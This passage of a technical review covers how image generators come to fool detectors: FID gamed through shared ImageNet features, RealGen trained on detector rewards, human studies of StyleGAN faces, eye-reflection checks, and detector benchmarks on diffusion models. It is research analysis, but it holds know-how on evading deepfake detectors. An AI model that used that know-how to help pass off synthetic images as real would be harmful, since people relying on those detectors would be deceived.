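The separation was incomplete, however. Inception, the network inside Projected GAN, and at least one of the networks in Kumari and colleagues' bank had all learned their features by classifying ImageNet photographs. Both groups also saved their generators at several points in training and kept the version with the best FID.

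*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) investigated how much shared features matter. FID's features are only one linear step away from Inception's scores for the ImageNet classes. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so on portraits FID was most sensitive to areas outside the face, where Inception detected objects such as seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards. A generator can lower its FID by producing the right proportion of apparent seat belts, without making better faces.

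To measure the effect, they generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and left every image unchanged. They gave each image a weight, adjusted the weights to minimize the FID, and then drew 50,000 images, using the weights as probabilities. The FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78. There was no clear visible difference in the images, though an improvement of that size should be obvious. The images with the highest weights and those with the lowest had about the same proportions of realistic and visibly flawed faces.

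Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then calculated the same kind of distance with features from three other networks. The table shows how much the selection changed the distance in each case.

| Source of the features | What the network had learned | Faces | Cats | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (ordinary FID) | Classifying ImageNet | −66% | −63% | −63% |
| ResNet-50 | Classifying ImageNet | −37% | −42% | −33% |
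| SwAV | ImageNet pictures without class labels | −13% | −9% | −10% |
| CLIP | Matching other pictures with captions | −4% | −11% | −5% |

In this experiment, Inception was the in-loop detector, and selecting images took the place of training. More than half of the improvement carried over to ResNet-50, which has a different architecture but learned the same task. Very little carried over to SwAV or CLIP. An evaluator who used only ResNet-50 as an outside check would have wrongly concluded that the images were much better.

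The same thing can happen by accident when a discriminator uses ImageNet features. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared a Projected GAN with a StyleGAN2 that had roughly the same FID on faces. The Projected GAN produced many more distorted faces, and its images were significantly farther from real photographs when measured with CLIP's features. At least some of its good FID therefore came from reproducing ImageNet-like details that barely affect how real a face looks.

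Sauer and colleagues had already found a conflict of this kind in their own data. They asked 28 people to compare sheets of images from three GANs and from the real collections. The percentages below are the shares of all comparisons that two of the GANs won on realism. The real images and the third GAN won the rest.

| Images | FID, StyleGAN2 | FID, Projected GAN | Wins, StyleGAN2 | Wins, Projected GAN |
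|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 7.32 | 3.08 | 32% | 5% |
| Churches | 5.85 | 1.59 | 16% | 9% |
| Bedrooms | 11.53 | 1.52 | 5% | 16% |
| Pokémon | 40.38 | 26.36 | 10% | 38% |

Projected GAN had the better FID on all ten collections in the study, but StyleGAN2 won more comparisons on four of them. On faces, Projected GAN also had the better CLIP-based distance, by 27% compared with 58% for FID, so checking with CLIP would not have revealed the problem. StyleGAN2 stopped training early in this comparison, after 10 million images, which may be why it did worse on both measures. FID also rewards variety, which is hard to judge from a sheet of nine pictures.

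Kumari and colleagues' results were less contradictory. People preferred the images from their method in 63.5% of comparisons for cats and 60.5% for churches when the models were trained on 1,000 photographs of each. People preferred the method's faces in only 53.8% of comparisons, although the FID for faces had fallen by almost half.

The problem extends beyond GANs. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 measures with human judgment and found that FID and other common scores did not reflect how realistic people considered the best diffusion models. The paper recommended using features from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled pictures. But any replacement stays independent only while developers keep it and closely related networks out of training. Kumari and colleagues' bank already included DINO, DINOv2's predecessor.

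Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still considered FID highly dependable for following a single training run, and said that improvements from small adjustments usually correspond to better images. It becomes unreliable for comparing different architectures or training methods, because one may be better at reproducing ImageNet features. Tests of transfer nearly always involve such a comparison. A low FID after training with a new discriminator may mean that the images would pass many detectors, or only that Inception and the discriminator respond to the same features.

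### AI-image detectors as rewards

Diffusion models don't need a discriminator, but developers can train a finished diffusion model to score better with detectors. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RealGen* to remove the smooth, oily-looking skin common in generated portraits. They started from FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model that makes pictures from written descriptions, and used reinforcement learning. The generator makes several images, detectors score them, and training makes results like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Unlike a GAN's generator, this one gets no correction for each pixel, and the detectors don't change as it improves.

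Two detectors supplied rewards. Forensic-Chat is a language model that can inspect images for visible flaws, and OmniAID is a specialized detector that also picks up traces people can't see. A third reward measured whether the picture still matched the description. Ye and colleagues kept two other judges out of training: Effort, another specialized detector, and GPT-5, which they instructed to examine the places where flaws often occur. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, that each judge assigned to an image being real. For the last column, a language model trained with the same rewards first expanded the description.

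| Judge | Role | FLUX.1-dev | RealGen | RealGen, expanded descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat | In-loop | 40.9 | 70.6 | 80.8 |
| OmniAID | In-loop | 21.3 | 37.9 | 47.2 |
| Effort | Held out | 14.9 | 31.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5 | Held out | 43.0 | 92.8 | 96.7 |

The ability to fool one detector clearly transferred to another to some degree. Effort's score rose by about as many points as OmniAID's, although only OmniAID was used in training. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the rise. When Ye and colleagues used rewards based on which pictures people like, Effort's score fell slightly, to 12.8 with one reward and 11.5 with another.

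A model can score well with one of these detectors and poorly with another. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 got 75.6 from Forensic-Chat, higher than RealGen without expanded descriptions, but only 5.7 from Effort. FLUX-Krea and SRPO, two models tuned for realism without detector rewards, scored above FLUX.1-dev with all four judges. RealGen with expanded descriptions scored highest with each judge.

Ye and colleagues concluded that RealGen had learned realism that generalizes instead of merely exploiting the detectors in its reward. The evidence is strongest for visible flaws. In direct comparisons, GPT-5 picked RealGen's image over a real photograph 43% of the time, or 50% with expanded descriptions, compared with 13% for FLUX.1-dev. For hidden traces, the case depends on Effort, whose average score for RealGen images was still closer to fake than real. Both Effort and OmniAID build on large pretrained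 vision networks, so they may share features, as FID and Projected GAN did. The averages also don't show how many RealGen images would get past Effort at a threshold that rarely flags photographs.

In *GenShield*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used detection as a guide instead of a reward. Their system describes the flaws in a generated image and repairs them, repeating until it finds no more. To train it, they had an image editor repair flawed pictures and asked human experts to discard the bad repairs. The system also learned to detect generated images, and learning the two tasks together improved both. Detection accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 96.4% for a version that learned only detection, and the repaired pictures scored higher than those from a version that learned only repair.

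The in-loop detector in GenShield is thus part of the system, but the system never uses its verdict as a score to maximize. The outside judges were GPT-5.2 and 20 volunteers, who checked the repaired images for errors in structure, physics and shape. Averaged over the three kinds of error, GPT-5.2 found flaws in 15% of cases and the volunteers in 16%. The figures were 24% and 25% for the editor that had produced the training examples. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that repairs guided by one detector also satisfy other judges of visible flaws. But these judges are not forensic detectors, so the result doesn't extend to hidden traces.

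In research on forensic detectors, attacks designed to fool one detector have often worked poorly against others, though some studies report that they transfer more widely.

### What seems to predict transfer

Shared features are the best-supported predictor, but the direction of sharing also matters. Sauer and colleagues measured the distance between real and generated images at each of the four depths of their pretrained network, and compared it with the distance for a GAN with an ordinary discriminator. When they used discriminators at only the two shallowest depths, without mixing, the distance at the deepest was 47% of the ordinary GAN's. When they used a discriminator only at the deepest, the distance at the shallowest was almost 11 times the ordinary GAN's.

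The deep features are calculated from the shallow ones, so two collections of images with identical distributions at a shallow layer would also have identical distributions at every deeper layer. The reverse is not true, because the network discards detail along the way. Success at fooling one detector should therefore transfer more easily to a detector that retains less of the same information than to one that retains more. Difficulty in training also played a part, since the generator trained only against the deepest features did worse than the ordinary GAN even on those features.

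Adding more in-loop detectors helps mainly when they differ. Kumari and colleagues tested this by giving StyleGAN2 different kinds of second discriminator:

| Second discriminator | FID, 1,000 faces | FID, 1,000 cats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.57 | 41.14 |
| Same design as the first | 17.59 | 37.01 |
| CLIP's architecture with random weights | 19.10 | 33.77 |
| CLIP with its learned features | 11.63 | 15.49 |

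Adding a second copy of the same design made little difference, as did adding an untrained network with a new architecture. The large gain came from CLIP's learned features. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, so shared ImageNet labels are unlikely to explain most of this improvement. The choice of network also mattered. The FID on faces was 10.58 with the three networks whose features best separated real from generated images, and 13.88 with the three whose features separated them worst.

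Transfer also depends on whether anyone retrains the held-out detector. A fixed detector may fail only because the new images' traces are unfamiliar, as happened when Wang and colleagues tested their ProGAN-trained detector on BigGAN. Ye and colleagues did not retrain Effort on images from RealGen, so RealGen's higher scores could mean that its images have fewer traces or that their traces are unfamiliar to Effort.

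Kumari and colleagues came closer to a test with retraining. In their experiment with 1,000 faces, they repeatedly fitted new linear classifiers to the features of all eight networks, using the generator's latest images each time. Accuracy fell for most of the networks. Only three had become discriminators, so accuracy must also have fallen for some that played no part in the generator's updates. The generator had therefore removed differences that newly trained detectors could otherwise have used.

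But a linear classifier is a weak detector, and these had few images to learn from. A stronger detector might have found many remaining traces, as a new spectral classifier did in StyleGAN2's faces after the generator was trained with a second discriminator for the spectrum. A decisive test would be to train a strong new detector on each generator's images from before the additional training, and again on its images from after, using features that none of the detectors used in training share.

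## Experiments on people, and checks of eyes, light and geometry

People are also held-out detectors, though they resemble a discriminator much less than one pretrained network resembles another. Psychologists have tested people mostly on faces from NVIDIA's StyleGAN series.

### Judging StyleGAN2 faces

In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) paired 400 StyleGAN2 faces with 400 photographs of people of similar age, race, gender and general appearance. They asked 315 paid participants to classify 128 of the 800 faces each, one at a time, as real or synthetic. The participants were right 48.2% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

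A second group of 219 people first learned about common flaws in generated faces, then found out after each answer whether it was correct. Their accuracy was 59.0%.

A third group of 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked, from 1 to 7. The synthetic faces averaged 4.82 and the real ones 4.48, according to Scientific American's *Humans Find AI-Generated Faces More Trustworthy Than the Real Thing*. Smiles can't explain the difference. People tend to trust smiling faces more, but Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces* reports that 65.5% of the real faces were smiling, compared with 58.8% of the synthetic ones. The researchers suggested that synthetic faces look more like an average face, which people tend to trust.

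Accuracy varied widely from image to image. Nightingale told Scientific American that a significant number of the faces were indistinguishable from real ones. Participants overwhelmingly recognized some others as fake.

### Faces that look more human than photographs

In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data from the first group and found that the result depended on race. They then ran a new experiment with 124 White American adults, using the White faces.

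| Faces | AI faces judged human | Real faces judged human |
|---|---|---|
| White, 2022 data | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| Non-White, 2022 data | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| White, new experiment | 65.9% | 51.1% |

In the 2022 data, these figures give an accuracy of 50.4% on non-White faces and 41.4% on White faces. White faces made up a quarter of the set, so overall accuracy was just below 50%.

On non-White faces, participants were 50% accurate, so their answers contained almost no information about which faces were real. On White faces, they were 41% accurate and would have scored almost 59% if they had reversed every answer. They were picking up a difference between real and generated faces, but they interpreted it backwards.

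Miller and colleagues explain this with face-space theory, which treats each face as a point whose distance from the centre represents how much the face differs from the average. Typical faces, which lie near the centre, seem familiar and are hard to remember. About 69% of the photographs used to train StyleGAN2 showed White people, so the generator may have learned the typical White face especially well. In the new experiment, the three faces that participants most often judged human were all synthetic, and four of the five they most often judged synthetic were photographs of real people.

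Participants who made more errors on AI faces tended to be more confident in their answers, with a correlation of 0.39.

In a second experiment with 610 adults, Miller and colleagues identified qualities that participants had misread, including facial proportions, familiarity and memorability. A machine-learning classifier that used such qualities distinguished real from generated faces with high accuracy. The generated faces therefore still differed from real ones in ways that people could perceive but misinterpreted.

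### Teaching people which cues to use

If people misread what they perceive, practice with the right cues should help more than a list of flaws. The University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* describes an experiment that briefly trained participants on a list of flaws, such as misaligned teeth, odd hairlines and mismatched ears. Afterward, typical participants scored only 51%, while super-recognizers, who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces, scored 64%.

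In 2026, Dawel, George and colleagues tried the other approach with 45 participants in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*. *People can learn to spot AI faces*, by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, describes the method. Participants rated about 100 faces on six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The researchers told them which faces were synthetic, but left them to work out how the qualities differed. Synthetic faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive.

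Before and after training, participants tried to pick the one synthetic face out of three. None of the test faces had been used in the training. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%. Everyone improved, and several people came close to 100%. Results from a control group that took the test twice without training ruled out practice with the test as the explanation. A Canadian laboratory got equally strong results, and online training worked as well as training in person.

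These scores aren't directly comparable with those for single faces, since guessing among three faces is right 33% of the time. Under a standard model of perceptual judgment, 40% on this task corresponds to about 55% on single faces, and 80% corresponds to about 80%. The improvement is still much larger than the one Nightingale and Farid found, although the two studies used different generators and different people.

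All the synthetic faces came from StyleGAN3, a later GAN in the same series. In ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, Dawel said the team still had to find out whether the training generalizes to other generators.

Miller and colleagues' theory may not hold for faces from every generator. According to PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces*, a computer model of face-space placed AI faces closer to the centre than real ones, as the theory predicts. But in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, which used faces from a diffusion model, participants rated the real faces as less distinctive than the synthetic ones and judged them human more often. The researchers noted that their faces were racially diverse, while Miller and colleagues' new experiment used only White ones, so the generator may not be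 the only reason for the difference. Memory tests also complicate the theory. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, people remembered AI faces better than human ones, although Dawel and colleagues list low memorability among the signs of a synthetic face.

### How people do with later generators

Images from diffusion models used to be easier to spot. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that US adults identified images from early versions of Midjourney, an image-generation service, about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%.

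*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) also found 54% accuracy, among 165 people who judged Midjourney images and real ones. But its researchers had chosen difficult cases, so the result is less informative about typical images. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 answers from a larger and more varied test, an online quiz run by Microsoft, and found that people were right 62% of the time. TechSpot reported that the most convincing fakes in that quiz included GAN-made faces, and that a detector Microsoft was developing had a success rate of 95%.

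Some recent systems fool people at least as well as StyleGAN2 did. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants recognized only 20% of the invented faces made with ChatGPT as synthetic, while they accepted 62% of the real photographs as real. They therefore judged the synthetic faces to be real more often than the photographs, as Miller and colleagues' participants had with White StyleGAN2 faces.

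### Reflections in the two eyes

A generated face can look convincing but have mismatched reflections in its eyes. The cornea, the clear front surface of the eye, reflects light like a small curved mirror. In a portrait, both eyes normally face the same lights and windows, so the bright spots on the two corneas should have nearly the same shape and position. In *Exposing GAN-generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights*, Hu, Li and Lyu (2020) noticed that these spots often differed in StyleGAN2 faces. One eye might have more spots, or a spot might be round in one eye and square in the other.

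Their program compares the eyes in five steps:

1. Find the face and mark the outlines of both eyes.
2. Find the circular edge of each cornea.
3. Keep only the pixels that are much brighter than the iris around them.
4. Shift the bright spots from one eye so that they line up with those from the other.
5. Divide the number of pixels that the two sets of spots share by the number that belong to either set.

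Suppose the bright area covers 40 pixels in each eye, and 30 of those pixels overlap after the shift. The two areas together cover 50 pixels, so the score is 30/50, or 0.6. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical reflections.

Hu and colleagues compared photographs from StyleGAN2's training collection with StyleGAN2 faces from a public website. The two groups' scores were clearly separated, with the generated faces scoring lower. Hu and colleagues published the two distributions but no accuracy figure. *Auguring Fake Face Images Using Dual Input Convolution Neural Network* puts the method's accuracy at 94%, but it cites the same source for this figure and for Nightingale and Farid's experiment, so the figure may not be reliable.

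The check works only if the person faces the camera, the lights are fairly far away, and both eyes are exposed to all of them. A lamp close to the face, or a window that only one eye reflects, can make a real photograph fail the check. If there are no reflections, the program has nothing to compare. StyleGAN2 faces usually meet these conditions, probably because the generator was trained on portraits that do.

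Hu and colleagues attributed the mismatch to the generator's lack of understanding of facial anatomy, especially of how the parts of a face relate. Each eye can look normal on its own, like each earring in a mismatched pair. A highlight of 40 pixels also takes up only about 0.004% of a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, so it may have had little effect on the discriminator's score.

*Robust Attentive Deep Neural Network for Exposing GAN-generated Faces* (2021) replaced the fixed rule with a neural network that learns to compare the reflections. This makes the check more flexible but harder to explain. The original method was attractive partly because it was easy to explain, since an examiner can show anyone two enlarged eyes that reflect different windows.

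### Irregular pupils

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Eyes Tell All*, looked at the pupils instead. A healthy pupil is nearly round, so in a photograph it appears as a circle or, from an angle, an ellipse. They found irregular pupils in many high-quality GAN faces, and attributed them to the GAN's lack of physiological constraints, such as a requirement that pupils be round. Their program traces the outline of each pupil and analyses its shape, and they reported that it worked well at separating StyleGAN2 faces from photographs.

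This check needs only one eye and no reflections, so it can be used on some pictures that the reflection check can't. But disease or surgery can also make a real pupil irregular, and in a small or heavily compressed picture the outline may be only a few pixels across.

### Do the eye checks still work?

Both groups tested their methods on StyleGAN2, a generator from 2019. Earlier clues in the eyes had already proved short-lived. Faces from older GANs sometimes had irises of different colours, and reflections that were missing or reduced to a white blob. *GAN-generated Faces Detection* (2022) notes that StyleGAN2 largely corrected the reflections. In July 2026, an AI expert interviewed for CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* said that unnatural eyes and distorted fingers had largely disappeared from AI images.

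Generated eyes can look natural and still have mismatched reflections, and the rules of optics don't depend on the type of generator. A better generator may still learn to follow those rules from examples. In a recent picture, mismatched reflections are a good reason to look more closely, but matching reflections and round pupils are no evidence that the picture is real.

### Why people were fooled when other networks were not

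StyleGAN2 was trained to fool a neural network. Its faces also fooled people, who had no part in that training, but Schwarz and colleagues' spectral classifier identified nearly all of the faces as generated.

Some of this gap comes from comparing trained detectors with untrained people. About an hour of practice helped participants in Dawel and colleagues' study, much as retraining can help a held-out detector. But practice can't teach people to see a faint excess at the highest frequencies, which a classifier can measure directly.

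People and discriminators may also respond to similar features. Both are sensitive to strong structure, such as the position of the eyes or the shape of the jaw, and both largely miss faint, fine-scale variation. If so, a generator that corrects whatever most affects the discriminator's score would also correct most of what people notice, but leave the traces that forensic detectors measure.

But the overlap is far from complete. People could easily see the droplets in the first StyleGAN's images, and they rarely judged Projected GAN's faces to be the more realistic ones, despite its better FID.

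Developers also look at their generators' output and change what they don't like. StyleGAN2's developers, for example, removed the droplets, which a team relying on FID alone would have had little reason to do. Outside the training loop, people therefore decided which designs to keep, without ever supplying a gradient.

An outer loop of this kind provides very little information, perhaps a single verdict on a whole design, whereas the discriminator provides a correction for every pixel. But the outer loop can change things that gradients can't, because training adjusts the generator's weights and only a developer can remove a step from its architecture.

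People then select again among the finished images. Nightingale and Farid's White AI faces had plain or blurred backgrounds, and none had obvious flaws, because someone had screened them. Miller and colleagues defended this by arguing that people who use such faces in the real world screen them too. For *Capturing variability in children's faces*, researchers generated 50,000 faces with StyleGAN2, and one researcher searched them by hand for children, discarding any with irregular features. They had also set the generator's truncation to 0.75, which cuts each face's deviation from the average by a quarter in the generator's internal coordinates. Where experimenters use truncation, some of the averageness that people learn to recognize may come from that setting rather than from the generator's training.

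Screening by eye removes only flaws that people can see and that vary from image to image. If every image has the same peak at the highest frequency, choosing among them will not remove it. Like shared sensitivity, screening would therefore produce images that satisfy people but fail a spectral test.

Screening finished images can't be the main reason people were fooled, because the generator's images already had most of the visible structure right before anyone discarded a picture. The researchers who generated the 50,000 faces described all of them as realistic, with only occasional abnormalities such as misshapen earrings. It is harder to establish how much of that realism came from the discriminator and how much came from years of design choices made by people looking at samples.

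Diffusion models can learn without a discriminator, and people's accuracy on their images still fell close to chance as the models improved. This suggests that a discriminator isn't essential for fooling people. Any training method that penalizes large visible errors might eventually produce images that fool people if developers also reject bad-looking results. Nightingale and Farid's result is therefore not a clear example of fooling that transferred from a discriminator to a held-out detector, because people had already influenced both the design of StyleGAN2 and the choice of faces in the test.

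## Old and new detectors on the generators that followed GANs

Diffusion models are a useful comparison for GANs because their main training uses no detector. Developers add noise to pictures and train the network to estimate that noise. If detectors that worked on GAN images fail on diffusion images, then detectors can fail even when a generator's main training doesn't reward evading them.

### Why detectors of GAN images missed diffusion images

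Wang and colleagues' ProGAN-trained detector had generalized well to most other GANs. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee tried it on newer generators and reported its accuracy on photographs and on generated images separately:

| Test generator | Type | Photographs labelled correctly | Generated images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
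| CycleGAN | GAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
| GauGAN | GAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| Guided diffusion | Diffusion | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| Latent diffusion | Diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| DALL-E | Autoregressive (builds a picture piece by piece) | 99.6% | 4.9% |

On the last three generators, overall accuracy was about 52%. The detector wasn't guessing, though. It called almost every picture real.

To find out why, Ojha and colleagues examined the values in the detector's second-to-last layer for ProGAN images, diffusion images, and the photographs used to train each generator. The ProGAN images formed a tight cluster, while the other three groups mixed together in a looser one. The detector had learned what a ProGAN image looks like but nothing distinctive about photographs, so "real" had become what they call a sink class, containing anything without GAN traces. A classifier can bring its training error down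 by recognizing one pattern, and learning more would reduce the error little further.

They also averaged the fine detail of 2,000 images from each of several generators. The resulting spectra showed a distinct repeating pattern for StarGAN and CycleGAN but not for the two diffusion models. Diffusion images may have traces of their own, but this detector had never learned them.

To fix this, they used features that had not been trained to separate real images from fake ones. They passed each image through CLIP, kept CLIP's weights fixed, and gave the image the label of its nearest neighbour among stored photographs and ProGAN images. On unseen diffusion and autoregressive models, accuracy was about 26 percentage points higher than with Wang and colleagues' detector. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) describes a newer detector, also trained only on ProGAN images and matching photographs,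 that averages 97.3% on the benchmark from the 2023 paper. GAN images can therefore be enough to train a detector for early diffusion models, provided the detector doesn't rely only on the easiest clue.

### Discriminators inside diffusion systems

Many diffusion systems include a part trained against a discriminator, which complicates the comparison between GANs and diffusion models. Most popular systems remove noise from a compressed version of the picture rather than from its pixels. In a latent diffusion model, the design behind Stable Diffusion, an encoder compresses pictures into a small grid of values, the diffusion network works on that grid, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion's grid has 64 by 64 positions with four values each, which is 1/48 as many values as the picture has. The decoder has to double the width and height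 three times, so it has the same upsampling problem as a GAN's generator.

Developers train the encoder and decoder together to reproduce photographs. Penalizing only pixel errors tends to produce blurry results, so Rombach and colleagues, who introduced latent diffusion, added a perceptual loss and a discriminator that classifies small image patches.

Developers sometimes use a discriminator again when they distil a slow diffusion model into a faster one. SDXL Turbo, from 2023, learned to produce a picture in a single step partly by fooling a discriminator. Latent consistency models, another fast family, were distilled without one.

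The detector results above allow a rough check on how much this matters. Wang and colleagues' detector missed about 97% of images from latent diffusion, which has a decoder trained partly against a discriminator. It also missed about 95% of images from guided diffusion, which works directly on pixels and has neither a decoder nor a discriminator. The two systems differ in many other ways, but the detector clearly failed even on images made without an adversarially trained decoder.

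### Detectors that look for decoder traces

Every image from a latent diffusion model passes through the model's decoder, so any trace the decoder leaves should appear regardless of what the picture shows. AEROBLADE, which Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer published in 2024, uses this without training a classifier. It runs the image under test through the model's encoder and decoder and measures how much the image changes. A picture that came from that decoder should change little, while a photograph usually changes more.

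The difference shrinks as generators improve. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images*, explain this for detectors that reconstruct an image with a full diffusion model. Reconstruction introduces some random error of its own. Suppose this error changes a pixel by 5 brightness levels, and a good generator's inability to reproduce a photograph exactly adds only 1 more. The photograph changes by 6 levels and the generated image by 5, which is hard to tell apart when the random part varies between images. Qi and colleagues reconstruct the image twice and subtract the second change from the first:

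|x − R(x)| − |R(x) − R(R(x))|

Here x is the image and R(x) is its reconstruction. If the random error is about the same both times, it cancels, leaving 1 for the photograph and 0 for the generated image. Combining this measure with the ordinary one improved on the strongest earlier detector by about 20% to 30%.

Reconstruction-based detection requires a suitable generative model at test time. The detector in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* needs one only for training. Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) passed 179,257 photographs through a latent diffusion model's encoder and decoder, skipped the diffusion step, and labelled the results fake. They then trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish the photographs from their reconstructions. Each fake had the same subject, size and shape as its original, so the ResNet-50 had almost nothing to learn from except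 the decoder's traces.

The detector recognized images from later versions of Stable Diffusion, other latent models and the commercial service Midjourney, and often did better than the best existing detectors. Rajan and colleagues also trained a version on abstract computer-drawn pictures and reconstructions of them, and it still worked on natural-looking fakes.

So a held-out detector could find the decoder's traces even though the decoder had trained against a discriminator. Wang and colleagues' detector trained on ProGAN reconstructions had mostly failed, but each reconstruction came from a fresh copy of the network, whereas Rajan and colleagues used one finished decoder throughout. The useful traces probably depend on a network's particular weights as well as its architecture, which the experiment with ten ProGANs also suggested. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection*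 (2025) repeated the work and found that a detector trained on one decoder's reconstructions caught images from models with that decoder but struggled with images from other models.

### Differences in compression, size and source

Rajan and colleagues matched their images carefully because a detector can score well without learning anything about the generator. Photographs in a test collection are often JPEG files from the web, while generated images may never have been compressed. Grommelt and others showed in "Fake or JPEG?" (2024) that detectors trained on GenImage, a widely used collection of more than a million images, had learned to use differences in compression and image size.

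The problem can be subtle, as with an earlier detector by Corvi and others. All the fakes in its training set measured 256 by 256 pixels, while many of the photographs were larger. During training, the program cropped a random piece of each picture and resized it to 256 by 256. If the piece covered half the picture's area, the program had to enlarge a square of about 181 pixels from a fake but shrink a piece of about 453 by 339 from a 640 by 480 photograph. The classifier could therefore learn to associate enlargement with fakes. Rajan and colleagues found that resizing a picture could change the detector's verdict.

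Such shortcuts can make a detector look better or worse than it is. A detector that has learned to treat compression as a sign of a photograph will score very well on a test with the same imbalance. But it may miss a compressed fake, even from a generator in its training set, and the failure will look like an improvement in the generator.

### AIGI-26: 26 generators from 2025 and 2026

*AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested published detectors on current generators. Its benchmark contains 253,200 images, half of them photographs and half from 26 generators, including GPT-Image-2, Midjourney V7, Nano Banana 2 and FLUX.2-klein. Fourteen of the generators date from 2025 and 12 from 2026.

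To guard against shortcuts, they searched a large web collection for photographs with subjects like those of the generated images, gave both groups the same eight picture sizes, removed the metadata, and saved everything as JPEG at the highest quality. These steps don't completely equalize the files' histories. They cropped and resized the photographs but mention no such step for the generated images, and saving a web photograph again at high quality doesn't erase traces of earlier compression.

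Ding and colleagues first ran the detectors as released. They then retrained the detectors on 12,660 benchmark images, about 240 from each generator, and tested them on the remaining 240,540. The table shows accuracy in per cent for seven of the 17 detectors, and the share of generated images each caught before retraining. The last two columns show how the retrained versions did on two outside collections.

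| Detector | As released | Fakes caught as released | Retrained | DailyBench | Treasure-37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 52.8 | 9.4 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 68.0 |
| Ojha and colleagues (CLIP) | 52.9 | 50.9 | 78.5 | 52.9 | 62.0 |
| AIDE | 49.7 | 0.1 | 87.1 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| Effort | 47.6 | 9.3 | 70.3 | 53.3 | 58.4 |
| BSF | 50.0 | 0.1 | 56.1 | 49.6 | 62.3 |
| LTD | 50.0 | 3.7 | 87.1 | 51.9 | 66.3 |
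| MAFDNet (Ding and colleagues) | – | – | 88.5 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

None of the 15 detectors available as released scored above 55.4%. A better threshold would have helped little, since the highest AP was 59.2%. Most classified nearly every image as real, as Wang and colleagues' detector had done with early diffusion images. The CLIP method avoided this, but it was right only about half the time on both photographs and generated images.

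Some of these designs had looked very strong on earlier generators. *SlopeGuard* (2026) reports that LTD and BSF score about 94% on AIGCDetectBench, which mixes GANs with older diffusion models. Effort, the held-out judge in Ye and colleagues' test of RealGen, also did poorly on the newer generators, which supports the suspicion that RealGen's traces were merely unfamiliar to it.

Retraining raised Wang and colleagues' detector from 52.8% to 84.8%, which put a design from 2019 fourth among the 17. The design was capable of detecting modern images but had lacked examples to train on. Several newer designs remained close to chance, though Ding and colleagues used the published training settings without tuning them for the new data.

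MAFDNet, their own detector, was the most accurate, at 88.5%, although it has only about a million weights. One branch applies fixed filters that bring out fine texture, colour differences, and the detail an image loses when it is shrunk to half size and enlarged again. A second branch measures the frequency spectrum in 16 bands and four directions. The filters alone gave 80.9% and the spectrum alone 70.6%. MAFDNet evidently relied heavily on fine detail, because a blur with a standard deviation of one pixel cut its accuracy to 60%.

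All 26 generators contributed to the training set, so the 88.5% does not show how well the detector would do on a new one. The two outside collections contain images from both familiar and unfamiliar generators, and MAFDNet's accuracy fell to about 70% on each. After retraining, other detectors often made the opposite error from before. As released, LTD had called nearly everything real, but the retrained version labelled 90% of the photographs in DailyBench fake.

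On nine generators absent from training, MAFDNet's accuracy ranged from 65.6% on Kolors to 81.6% on Qwen-Image-2512. It did no better on some generators it had trained on when the test images came from another collection, even though the generators had the same names. Its accuracy on GPT-Image-2 fell from 96.8% on AIGI-26 images to 79.9% on DailyBench images. On Nano Banana 2, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 62.8%, and AP on the DailyBench images was 49.4%, no better than chance.

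The detector had probably learned something about AIGI-26's photographs or files as well as its generators. Differences in prompts, or unannounced changes to the commercial models, might explain some of the loss. Another clue comes from five sets of generated images that Ding and colleagues took from an older benchmark. All five were among the seven easiest for MAFDNet, with an average accuracy of 96.6%. MAFDNet averaged 91.4% on images from the six models that Ding and colleagues accessed online and 84.6% on images from the 15 they ran themselves. The reused images may be easier because of how the older benchmark's team processed and saved them, but the five commercial models that generated them may also leave stronger traces.

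### 33 generators that the detector had never trained on

In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) tested their detector, FOX, on 33 generators it had not been trained on, 14 of them from after December 2024. FOX builds on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They adapted it with photographs and 360,000 fakes, 98.4% of which came from one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

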